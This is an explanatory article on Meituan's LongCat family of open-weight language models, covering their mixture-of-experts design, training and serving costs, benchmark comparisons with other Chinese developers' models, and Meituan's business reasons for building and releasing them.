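# Meituan's LongCat among China's open-weight AI developers in 2025

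## What is LongCat, and how does it work?

LongCat is a family of large language models from Meituan, the company that runs China's largest food-delivery service. Wang Xing founded Meituan in Beijing in 2010 as a site for group discounts, and it has since grown into an app for meals, groceries, hotel rooms and restaurant reviews. The technology news site VentureBeat (2025) reports that Meituan has more than 770 million customers a year and 14.5 million merchants. In late summer 2025, Meituan released LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters that anyone can download.

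A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that then determine how the model continues a text. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download, run and modify its weights. Meituan, like many developers, prefers the term "open source", which slightly overstates how open LongCat is. The release includes the weights and the code to run them but not the text Meituan trained the model on, so an outsider can modify LongCat but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

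The figure of 560 billion parameters also overstates how much computation LongCat-Flash does. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. A conventional model uses all its parameters to process every token. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters in total, but only 27 billion on average are active, which means they are used to process a given token.

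The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token requires, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert at any time. LMSYS's *LongCat-Flash* (2025), a deployment guide by Meituan's engineers, lists eight Nvidia H20 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each as the minimum hardware for a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte. The uncompressed weights need sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company can rent such machines by the hour, but an ordinary desktop computer doesn't have enough memory for the model.

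### The releases of 2025 and their licence

LongCat-Flash-Chat, the first release, was public by 31 August at the latest, and probably a day earlier. VentureBeat dates the release to 30 August. Kellogg (2025), in *Longcat-Flash-Chat (560B)*, a Bluesky thread of 31 August, linked to the model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and discussed Meituan's description of the design. *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, a catalogue page by the software vendor PromptLayer, dates the Hugging Face repository to 29 August, but a repository can exist before its owner makes it public. The official announcement came on Monday 1 September, according to Caixin's *Meituan Enters Open-Source AI Race With LongCat Model* (2025).

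LongCat-Flash-Chat is a "non-thinking" model, meaning that it answers directly. Its sibling LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which Meituan built on the same 560-billion-parameter base, writes out long intermediate steps first. The cloud provider Vultr dates the thinking model's release to 22 September on its page *LongCat Flash Thinking*, while VentureBeat gives 23 September. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the team first trained the base on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. They ran this second phase separately for science and mathematics, for coding, and for agentic tasks (those that a model completes over many steps by calling tools), then merged the resulting specialist models into one. Reinforcement learning took nearly 20% as much computing as the original pre-training.

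In November, Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Omni, which handles images, audio and video as well as text and can hold a spoken conversation. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes small additions to the LongCat-Flash backbone: the parts that take in pictures and sound and the part that produces speech have roughly 600 million parameters each. The backbone does the remaining processing, still with 27 billion active parameters.

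Meituan released the models under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Users may modify the model and sell products built on it, provided they include a copy of the licence. BestHub's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, a repost of a Meituan announcement, adds that users may also train other models on its outputs, including by distillation, in which a second model learns to imitate the first. Some developers forbid this. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Chat*, applies the licence to both weights and code but grants no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents. The evidence for Omni is thinner, as it comes from a hosting company's guide, immers.cloud's *Meituan LongCat*, which lists all the key LongCat models as MIT-licensed.

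### Experts that do nothing

The first of LongCat's two main design choices is to vary the amount of computation per token, because some tokens are much easier to predict than others. For example, "of" is easy to predict after "in spite". An ordinary mixture-of-experts model gives every token the same number of experts regardless. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return the token unchanged. The router always picks 12 of these 768 experts, and the token uses less computation when more of the 12 are zero-computation experts.

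In simplified form, the output of the expert block for a token x is

output(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₁₂E₁₂(x)

where the E's are the 12 chosen experts and each g is the router's score for that expert. For an ordinary expert, E(x) is the result of running x through a small neural network. For a blank, E(x) is just x.

Left alone, a model trained this way tends to neglect the blanks, since real computation helps it predict. The engineers therefore attach to every ordinary expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it ranks the candidates but leaves out when it weights their outputs. After each training step the bias moves:

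change in bias = μ × (target share − actual share)

Here μ sets the speed of adjustment, and the shares are fractions of all the router's picks. The target for each ordinary expert is one token in 64. An expert that received fewer tokens than that gets a higher bias, so the router picks it more often, and one that received more gets a lower bias. If all 512 meet the target, the average token uses eight ordinary experts, which leaves four places for blanks. The blanks need no bias. During training, the average settled to within 1% of eight after about 20 billion tokens, a tiny part of the run, while the standard deviation across tokens rose to about three, so some tokens used many more ordinary experts than others.

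This example follows two words of the phrase "signs of corrosion" through one layer and assumes for simplicity that each word is a single token. The counts are illustrative and are set one standard deviation above and below the average.

1. "Of" reaches the router as a list of 6,144 numbers. The router scores all 768 experts, adds the biases and takes the top 12, of which five are ordinary and seven are blanks. Five small networks run. The layer then adds up the twelve results, seven of which are copies of the input, each multiplied by its score.
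2. "Corrosion" goes through the same scoring, but 11 of its top 12 are ordinary experts and only one is a blank. Eleven networks run.
3. Both tokens move on to the next of the 28 layers, where a different router chooses afresh.

Each ordinary expert has about 38 million parameters, so in this layer "of" uses about 190 million expert parameters and "corrosion" about 415 million. If both used the same number of experts in every layer, "of" would activate about 24 billion parameters in total and "corrosion" about 30 billion. These totals are proportionally closer than the expert counts because attention (the part of each layer that relates a token to the ones before it) and some other components run for every token. Those components set the minimum of 18.6 billion parameters, which a token would use if it were sent only to blanks. The maximum is 31.3 billion, for a token that uses twelve ordinary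 experts in every layer.

The router learns during training how much computation to give each token, and it only partly gives more to harder ones. In the first layer, articles, prepositions and punctuation get fewer experts, as expected, but so do numbers, even in mathematics problems, where they matter. English text also gets more computation than Chinese or mathematical text. The engineers guess that early layers allocate computation by the kind of token and later ones by how difficult the next prediction is, but the pattern in the last layer is much fainter.

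A controlled comparison on a smaller model provides better evidence. One version used eight ordinary experts for every token, with 6 billion active parameters. The other chose 12 experts per token from a pool that included blanks. On average, eight of the 12 were ordinary experts, and the number of active parameters varied between 4.2 and 7 billion. For the same total computation, the second version had consistently lower prediction error.

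### Computing while the data travels

The second design choice addresses the time chips spend waiting for data. The experts of a model this size do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many. Each layer must send tokens to the chips that hold their experts ("dispatch") and bring the results back ("combine"). In a conventional design, the chips are mostly idle during these transfers.

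LongCat's layers contain two attention blocks and ordinary dense networks as well as the experts. A shortcut carries the output of the first attention block straight to the experts, so that dispatch can begin at once while the rest of the layer carries on. When the model is serving users, the sequence is:

1. The first attention block runs alone, because everything else depends on its output.
2. Tokens travel to their experts. Meanwhile a dense network runs and the second attention block begins its preparatory step.
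3. The experts compute.
4. Results travel back, while the second attention block finishes and another dense network runs.

During training, the share of time spent on communication that did not overlap with computation fell from 25.3% to 8.4%. If computation took as long as before, each training step became about 18% shorter. To check whether the reordering harms the model, the engineers trained models of several sizes, up to 193 billion total parameters, with and without the shortcut. The training curves were nearly identical.

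During serving, communication takes about 700 of the 1,030 microseconds that each layer needs, by the engineers' theoretical estimate, so the shortcut mostly lets other work run during communication without adding time. LongCat's layers are slightly slower than those of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model Meituan uses for comparison, but LongCat is faster overall because it has 28 layers to DeepSeek's 61.

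Kellogg thought all this reflected American export controls, which limited how fast chips sold to China could exchange data more than how fast they could calculate. Meituan serves LongCat on one such chip, Nvidia's H800. The guess is plausible, though Meituan's engineers give the more general reason that communication becomes the bottleneck in any large mixture-of-experts model.

Both ideas came from earlier work, which Meituan's engineers credit. The blanks come from *MoE++* (2024) by Peng Jin and colleagues and from similar "null experts" in *AdaMoE* (2024) by Zihao Zeng and colleagues. The shortcut comes from Weilin Cai and colleagues, also in 2024. Lean Wang and colleagues had already proposed steering traffic with a bias adjusted in fixed steps; Meituan made the step depend on the size of the gap. The memory-saving form of attention comes from DeepSeek's published work. Meituan's contribution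 was mostly to combine these techniques, make the adjustments that kept the combination stable, and show that it works at 560 billion parameters.

### The training run and the cost of serving

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using "tens of thousands of accelerators". By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, this took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meituan does not name the chips used for training and mentions the H800 only for serving. For the model's much larger 2026 successor, *LongCat-2.0*, the company specifies purpose-built AI chips.

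To save computing power, the team searched for good training settings on a model one-eighth as wide, then used a formula to scale them up to the full-size model. They also briefly trained a 14-layer model and stacked two copies of it to make the 28-layer one. In their smaller experiments, models grown this way ended up better than models that started from random numbers. Hardware failed 20 times during the run, and software recovered each time without human help.

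LongCat-Flash's headline serving figures are a speed of more than 100 tokens a second and a cost of $0.70 per million output tokens, which assumes that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. A chip that serves fewer people at once answers each of them faster but produces fewer tokens in total, so each token costs more. The measurements below come from the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, and each used 128 chips. The last column applies the same $2 rate throughout.

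| Model | Tokens per second, per user | Tokens per second, per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 35 | 3,785 | $0.15 |
| LongCat-Flash | 68.9 | 2,205 | $0.25 |
| LongCat-Flash | 100.5 | 804 | $0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 2,324 | $0.24 |

LongCat answers more than three times as fast as DeepSeek at about the same cost. The DeepSeek row uses data that DeepSeek published earlier in 2025, and its engineers may have improved on those figures since. Part of LongCat's speed also comes from a small add-on that guesses one token ahead for the main model to check, and about 90% of its guesses are right.

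People read at around 20 tokens a second, so a chatbot gains little from the top speed. Meituan wanted that speed for agents. An agent's instruction to a tool is typically 30 to 100 tokens long, and no one reads it. At 100 tokens a second, the model finishes it within about a second. The $0.70 covers only the text the model writes, not the cost of reading the prompt or of the hours when the chips are idle.

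## How did LongCat compare with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax?

LongCat's closest competitors in 2025 were open-weight models from five other Chinese companies. The table lists each developer's best-known open model from that year. All six are mixture-of-experts models.

| Developer | Type of company | Main open model of 2025 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
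| Meituan | Delivery and local services | LongCat-Flash | 560 billion | 27 billion on average | MIT |
| DeepSeek | AI start-up | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | AI start-up | Kimi K2 | 1,043 billion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | AI start-up | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |
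| MiniMax | AI start-up | MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion | MIT or modified MIT |

These licences all allow commercial use and modification. A "modified MIT" licence adds a condition from the developer to the standard text. Sources conflict on MiniMax-M2's licence. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives it as MIT, while the hosting company Featherless labels it "modified-mit" on its page *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-M2*.

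### The five rivals

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, set off the wave of releases that LongCat joined when it published the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts how investors were alarmed that the company had achieved so much with so little computing power, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history. Brand and Lambert, who track open models for the newsletter Interconnects, argue in *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (2025) that R1's permissive licence inspired many other Chinese labs to publish their weights too. One of these was Moonshot, which had kept its earlier Kimi models closed. Its first big open success was Kimi K2, which users liked for its performance and distinctive prose. DeepSeek and Moonshot each work on one main line of models at a time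 and try out ideas in small experiments first.

Like Alibaba, its competitor in food delivery, Meituan has a large business outside AI, but its releases in 2025 looked more like DeepSeek's, with one big base model and a few variants of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 66 models, from ones small enough for a laptop to ones that need a server, and includes specialised models for coding, images and speech. Alibaba is also a lead investor in Moonshot, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*.

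Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. Its technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a model that can answer directly or reason first, along with a 106-billion-parameter version, GLM-4.5-Air. The company's documentation lists *GLM-4.5* under the MIT licence. A 357-billion-parameter successor, *GLM-4.6* (2025), appeared on Hugging Face at the end of September.

MiniMax went furthest in cutting the computation per token. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's own report, M2 activates 9.8 billion parameters, just over a third of LongCat's average. Every token, easy or hard, uses eight of 256 experts. MiniMax also tried to reduce computation by restricting attention in some layers to nearby tokens, but abandoned the idea. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the reduced version did as well as the full one on two retrieval tests. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72 on one of them, against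 90 for the full version. This was a serious defect in a model meant for agents, which accumulate very long records of their work.

### Meituan's own tests

The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* compares LongCat-Flash-Chat with three of these rivals, all in non-thinking mode. It leaves out GLM and MiniMax (M2 did not exist yet). These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | LongCat-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-235B |
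|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench telecom | Serving a simulated customer with software tools | 73.68 | 38.50 | 67.50 | 25.60 |
| TerminalBench | Working at a computer's command line | 39.51 | 31.30 | 25.93 | 17.28 |
| VitaBench | Everyday service requests | 24.30 | 20.30 | 18.20 | 8.50 |
| IFEval | Obeying precise instructions | 89.65 | 86.69 | 88.91 | 88.54 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 60.40 | 66.00 | 64.60 | 48.40 |
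| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 61.25 | 49.27 | 50.66 | 68.33 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 73.23 | 74.90 | 75.76 | 77.43 |

The report covers 26 benchmarks, excluding safety tests. LongCat came first among the four Chinese models on nine of them: all five tool-use tests, all three instruction-following tests, and TerminalBench. It came last on four, including GPQA-diamond and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Qwen3 was clearly the best at mathematics.

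Some of these wins are weaker evidence than others. LongCat won AceBench, a tool-use test, by only 0.1 points. Meituan created VitaBench and Meeseeks, one of the instruction tests. Several of DeepSeek's scores, including the 66.0 on SWE-Bench, come from outside reports. Meituan ran the other two Chinese models on SWE-Bench itself, with a limit of 100 steps per task, so part of the gap between LongCat and DeepSeek on that test may come from differences in set-up.

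LongCat's strength in tool use probably comes from its training data. Meituan's engineers used language models to list 1,600 applications in 40 domains and built 80,000 mock tools from them. They then generated tasks with simulated users, who had different personalities and did not volunteer information. They controlled the difficulty by varying how much information the model had to process, how complicated the tools were and how hard the user was to deal with. VitaBench, which draws on Meituan's business, measures almost the same three things. Its tasks come with more than 30 tools on average and take over 60 rounds of interaction. A lead on VitaBench therefore mainly shows that LongCat learned what Meituan set out to teach it. τ²-Bench and TerminalBench are better evidence of a general skill because other organisations designed them.

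The weak GPQA result seems to have a different cause. Before the final stages of training, LongCat's base model scored 51.1 on GPQA, ahead of DeepSeek's base model at 47.2 and Kimi's at 45.9, but the order reversed in the finished chat models. LongCat's pre-training was evidently good enough, but its rivals gained more from the later stages.

Reasoning widened LongCat's lead in some areas but did not help in others. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* compares the September reasoning model with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode, and with GLM-4.5. The model scored 83.1 on τ²-Bench telecom, against 56.1 for GLM-4.5, the best of the other three. It also proved 67.6% of a set of theorems in computer-checkable form on the first try, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek and about 11% for the other two. But on SWE-Bench it scored 59.4, slightly below the non-thinking LongCat and behind both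 DeepSeek (66.0) and GLM-4.5 (64.2).

Zhipu reported a score of 91.0 for GLM-4.5 on the 2024 AIME competition, and Meituan measured 89.3, which is close enough to suggest that Meituan tested the model fairly, at least on that test. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on an updated model from January, says that rivals' search scores kept coming out lower in Meituan's set-up than in their developers' reports, so Meituan printed the developers' figures instead. Even by those figures, the new LongCat led at finding obscure facts on the web, with 73.1 on BrowseComp against 67.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its SWE-Bench score had risen to 70.0 but remained behind those of GLM-4.7 (73.8), DeepSeek-V3.2 (73.1) and Kimi K2 Thinking (71.3).

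### Why outside measures disagree

Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a ranking of open-weight models as of 4 December 2025 that includes two measures. The Arena score is a rating based on users' blind choices between two models' answers. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines the results of ten sets of test questions and tasks. The selection below pairs the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model where the ranking has both.

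| Model | Arena score | Arena coding score | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1442 | 1458 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1438 | 1450 | 66 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 (non-thinking) | 1382 | 1403 | 49 |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat (non-thinking) | 1420 | 1460 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 (non-thinking) | 1418 | 1457 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 (thinking) | 1416 | 1442 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 1418 | 1430 | 47 |
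| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 1417 | 1437 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 1368 | 1398 | 59 |

On the Arena, LongCat was near the top. Its coding score was the highest of the 25 models listed, and Meituan was one of only five Chinese developers whose models beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best open model from the United States. The differences at the top are small, however. On an Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of votes:

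expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GLM-4.6's 22-point overall lead over LongCat means users would prefer GLM-4.6 about 53% of the time. In coding, LongCat leads GLM-4.6 by two points, so users would prefer LongCat 50.3% of the time, which is practically a tie.

LongCat ranks much lower on the Index, 17 points behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, mainly because LongCat-Flash-Chat does not reason before it answers. In the table, switching on thinking adds 11 points to DeepSeek's Index score and 13 to Qwen's but changes their Arena scores by only a point or two. Long reasoning helps with hard problems that have a definite answer, while most people on the Arena ask for things that a good non-thinking model already does well. LongCat's score of 49 matches those of the non-thinking Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2. One smaller non-thinking Qwen model reached 57, so the lack of thinking does not fully explain LongCat's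 low score. OpenAI's model shows the reverse pattern, with a high Index score and a low Arena score.

Arena users typically compare two answers to a single coding request, while SWE-Bench requires a model to navigate a large existing codebase, change it and pass tests. A model can write code that people like and still be worse at this longer task, which is consistent with LongCat's results on both.

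LongCat-Flash-Thinking would be the fairest comparison with Kimi-K2-Thinking, but neither it nor any MiniMax model is among the 25. DeepLearning.AI's article puts MiniMax's M2 first among open-weight models on the Index at its release, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* places it slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b. So M2 scored about ten points above LongCat-Flash-Chat, with far fewer active parameters. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game the Arena, and that many models score differently in independent tests than in their developers' own.

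### Reputation and use

Specialists noticed LongCat quickly. Interconnects' ranking of 19 Chinese open-model labs, from the summer of 2025, does not include Meituan, which had yet to release the model. In November, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Lambert wrote that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were becoming household names and that Meituan might join them in 2026. Brand and Lambert's December list then sorted developers worldwide into tiers by their contributions to open models that year:

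- **Frontier:** DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot.
- **Close competitors:** Zhipu and MiniMax.
- **Noteworthy:** Meituan, along with Tencent, StepFun, Ant Group's Ling team, Google, Nvidia, IBM and Mistral.

The third tier includes stronger developers than its name suggests. Brand and Lambert thought many of them could move up simply by scaling up what they were already doing. Placement on the list depends on the quantity of releases as well as their quality, and Meituan had been publishing for less than four months.

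There is much less evidence of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models, mainly through downloads from Hugging Face. It also counts derivative models, which other people make by further training a published one, but only those with more than five downloads. The report also uses monthly figures for the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models.

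Qwen dominates in downloads and derivatives. It overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 and had 942 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Qwen models. Most of this comes from small models, which are cheap to run and easy to modify. DeepSeek had only 128 million downloads in January 2026. However, it leads among models above 250 billion parameters, LongCat's size class, with 47% of downloads. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, but the company's share had dropped to 31.1% by January 2026.

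Meituan is not on the list of Chinese developers in Lambert and Brand's report, and no LongCat model was among the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters as of May 2026. The tenth, a Qwen model, had 3.8 million downloads, so either LongCat-Flash had fewer or Lambert and Brand did not count it.

Low downloads would not set LongCat apart from most of its rivals. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Lambert and Brand also divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Kimi K2 Thinking's ratio stayed around 1, the level needed to make the top ten. The ratio for MiniMax's M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in early 2026, reached 20 after a month.

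Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model of LongCat's size. Automated software tests can download a small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one to the count. The figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, another model-sharing site, and whatever Meituan runs on its own servers. Lambert and Brand respond that all their data sources show similar trends. This supports the finding that Qwen and DeepSeek lead, but it is little evidence about LongCat, which may be missing from the data.

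### What changed in 2026

The rivals soon released new flagships, most of them larger than their predecessors. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and ranked first among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, another DeepLearning.AI article. In Zhipu's own tests, described in *GLM-5* (2026), it was about level with Moonshot's new Kimi K2.5 on reasoning. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February, and its largest open version has 397 billion parameters. DeepSeek released V4-pro, which has 1.6 trillion, in April. MiniMax kept to about 10 billion active parameters through several updates.

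Meituan matched DeepSeek on model size on 30 June with LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as LongCat-Flash, and activates about 48 billion per token. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that Meituan called it the country's first model of more than a trillion parameters trained entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek had used such chips to run V4-pro but not to train it, and training is far more demanding. Meituan mentioned "tens of thousands" of superpods, which are groups of chips with fast connections to one another, but did not name the supplier. Huawei is the likely supplier, because Meituan said it used Huawei's software for communication between chips.

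LongCat also had its first visible success with outside developers. At the end of April, Meituan anonymously put a preview of the model on OpenRouter, and by the end of June it was among the three most-used models there. Among requests from the coding tool Claude Code, it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have usually offered anonymous previews on OpenRouter for free. If this one was free too, its ranking shows that people found it useful enough to run for free, but not whether they would pay for it. Brand and Lambert note that MiniMax-M2, by contrast, remained one of the most-used models on OpenRouter in 2025 after its free period ended.

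LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November, with the same number of parameters, and can also take in images. Meituan again trained it wholly on Chinese chips, according to the Beijing News article *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026). Each of these chips has little memory, so the engineers divided the work to keep most of the traffic inside each superpod. In Meituan's results, the model scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 on several standard benchmarks. Unlike LongCat-Flash, it was not open-weight at release. TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026) reports that users could reach it through Meituan's chat service and its paid or free developer interface, and that the weights would follow on GitHub and Hugging Face.

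## Why did a delivery company train a model and give it away?

Meituan decided to train its own model rather than buy access to someone else's, and then made a separate decision to publish the weights. Wang Xing, the chief executive, has talked at length about the first decision. Explanations of the second come mostly from outsiders trying to work out what Meituan had to gain.

### Building instead of buying

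Lambert visited Meituan during a tour of Chinese AI labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he attributes models like LongCat to a "technology ownership mentality". Platforms such as Meituan and the payments company Ant Group expect language models to be central to their future products, so they want a strong one of their own to build on. Lambert writes that comparable American companies "would just buy services".

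Lambert's group visited Meituan and five other organisations in just 36 hours, and a fellow traveller warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that people at every lab were trying to look good. But Meituan's use of LongCat fits Lambert's account. Wang told investors in March 2025 that LongCat's share of the company's internal model use had risen from 10% at the start of 2024 to 68%, according to cls.cn's *Wang Xing* (2025). He also said that a customer-service agent built on Meituan's own model had raised efficiency by 20% and customer satisfaction by 7.5 percentage points. Caixin reported that staff were by then also using LongCat for coding, meetings, documents and short videos.

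Merchants use it too, through a set of AI agents called CatPaw. In a demonstration 秦 describes, LongCat-2.5 calculated a brand's profit on each sales channel and found that sales had grown 23.2% while profit had fallen 1.7%. CatPaw had served more than two million merchants by autumn 2026, according to *美团2026年Q3财报*, a report on Meituan's third-quarter results (勃潺, 2026).

All these figures come from Meituan, but KrASIA's *Meituan’s next act* (2025) quotes an employee who said most teams' AI work had not had a real impact yet: "We're doing it to stay relevant." Lambert says nearly the opposite, that these companies are not building models to keep up with a fashion. Both could be right, since the employee was talking about app features in early 2025 and Lambert about the underlying model.

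Wanting control doesn't fully explain why Meituan trained a model from scratch, since anyone could download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's weights, run them privately and tune them. Meituan did some of this. In early 2025 a label in its app said that DeepSeek-R1 helped pick the dishes for one of its discount services. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* describes combining LongCat with open-source models. Meituan also owns stakes in two rival developers, Moonshot and Zhipu. Its finance chief, Chen Shaohui, told shareholders that the Zhipu stake is about 3.9% (Momentum Works, *Full transcript of Meituan annual shareholder meeting*, 2026).

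Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that a company with its own model can fit it to its business and escape an outside supplier's prices and limits. Meituan's engineers, for example, designed LongCat-Flash for the fast, cheap tool calls that a service platform needs. One of the obvious outside suppliers was also Alibaba, Meituan's main rival in delivery. Hardware was another reason. Meituan began adapting its systems to Chinese chips in 2023, when the best foreign ones were hard to get, and Wang argues that training and serving its own models on them gives the company a lasting advantage in cost and control.

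Meituan does not plan to make a business of selling model output. When an analyst asked in August 2026 whether LongCat-2.0 could earn money beyond making the company more efficient, Wang replied, "We are not going to compete to be a token factory," according to Meituan's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He wants LongCat to strengthen the existing businesses. Meituan also still buys outside AI services, and Wang told shareholders in June that it was using them alongside its own computing capacity.

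### Publishing the weights

Meituan could have done all this with a private model. According to Lambert, it published the model because outside developers try it and report its faults for free, while Meituan keeps the versions it has tuned for its own products.

A company can get much of that testing without publishing anything, though. Developers used the OpenRouter preview of LongCat-2.0, code-named Owl Alpha, heavily without having the weights. Publishing the weights adds feedback from people who run and modify the model themselves, but there are probably few of them for a model this large. LongCat-2.5 was online-only at first, and Meituan had released its weights by late November, according to 勃潺.

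Reputation seems a more likely motive for a company known for its couriers. Lambert found that researchers in China move between labs about as readily as those in the San Francisco Bay Area, and often go where the mood seems best. Students do much of the core work. A published model and a detailed technical report let researchers and students judge a lab before they apply. The release got Meituan noticed. Within about ten weeks, Lambert named it as a possible future household name in the passage that Willison quoted. We don't know whether the release brought in better recruits, and Wang did not mention hiring when he explained LongCat's purpose in August 2026.

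DeepSeek's permissively licensed R1 had also changed the market that LongCat entered, and Hugging Face describes how other companies then changed their approach. Baidu, whose chief executive had spoken against open source, published its Ernie 4.5 models. Tencent first put DeepSeek's model into its consumer products and tested it at scale, then released more models of its own from May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D. The consumer technology company Xiaomi also began publishing language models. With R1 free to download, a newcomer would have struggled to charge for a closed model of similar quality, so Meituan gave up little by publishing.

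The state probably had less to do with it. China's "AI+" plan, which calls for using AI throughout the economy, came out in August 2025. Meituan released LongCat-Flash at the end of that month, so it must have trained the model before the plan appeared. The plan may still have made releasing the model more attractive. On his trip, Lambert heard many mentions of government interest or assistance. The assistance almost certainly included help with permits, but he couldn't tell how much there was overall. He saw no hint that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions.

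ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, faced the same government and the same competition from DeepSeek, yet it kept its best models closed. It has published some of its other work, such as a coding model, a model that operates software through its screen, and a set of test questions. Its Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so ByteDance had a successful AI product to protect. Meituan, Xiaomi and Ant Group make their money mainly from other things, so they lose few sales by giving their models away. Alibaba differs from them because it can rent computing power to people who build on Qwen.

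Given this comparison, the most convincing part of the explanation is that Meituan had little to lose by publishing, though it also had several modest reasons to do so. Lambert is less sure. He asked the labs why they release their best models and still finds it hard to separate self-interest from a real wish to support other developers.

### The fight over one-hour delivery

A price war that broke out in Meituan's main business that year may also explain LongCat. JD.com, an online retailer, entered food delivery in February 2025, and Alibaba soon made its own push through its shopping app, Taobao. Both were competing for instant commerce, the delivery of meals and shop goods within about an hour. Meituan had more than 70% of the food-delivery market at the time, according to KrASIA.

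The companies competed by offering discounts to customers and extra pay to couriers. Chen roughly estimates that the industry spent 200 billion yuan, or about $28 billion, in a little over a year. Yicai Global's *Meituan Skids After Second-Quarter Profit Sank 97%* reports that Meituan's profit for the second quarter of 2025 fell by 97% to 365 million yuan. In the next quarter, Meituan had an operating loss of more than 19 billion yuan, according to its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended September 30, 2025*.

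The table shows how each company's annual profit changed. The JD figures come from Caixin Global's *JD.com Swings to Loss as Fading Subsidies Hit Electronics Sales* (2026) and the Alibaba figures from Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. For both companies, the earlier year's profit is calculated from the reported percentage fall.

| Company | Financial year | Net profit or loss (billion yuan) | Year before (billion yuan) |
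|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | January to December 2025 | −23.4 | 35.8 |
| JD | January to December 2025 | 19.6 | about 41 |
| Alibaba | April 2025 to March 2026 | 102.1 | about 126 |

Meituan suffered most because the fight was over its main source of profit. Its core local business went from an operating profit of 52.4 billion yuan in 2024 to a loss of 6.9 billion. Profit at JD's established retail business rose in 2025, but the operating loss on its new businesses, including food delivery, grew from 2.9 billion yuan to 46.6 billion, according to Yicai Global's *JD.Com's Annual Profit Halves on Costly China Food Delivery Push*.

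Alibaba's net profit understates the damage because investment gains helped support it. Its operating income fell by 85% in the September quarter of 2025 and by 74% in the December quarter. Both times, Alibaba listed instant commerce first among the causes, ahead of spending on technology.

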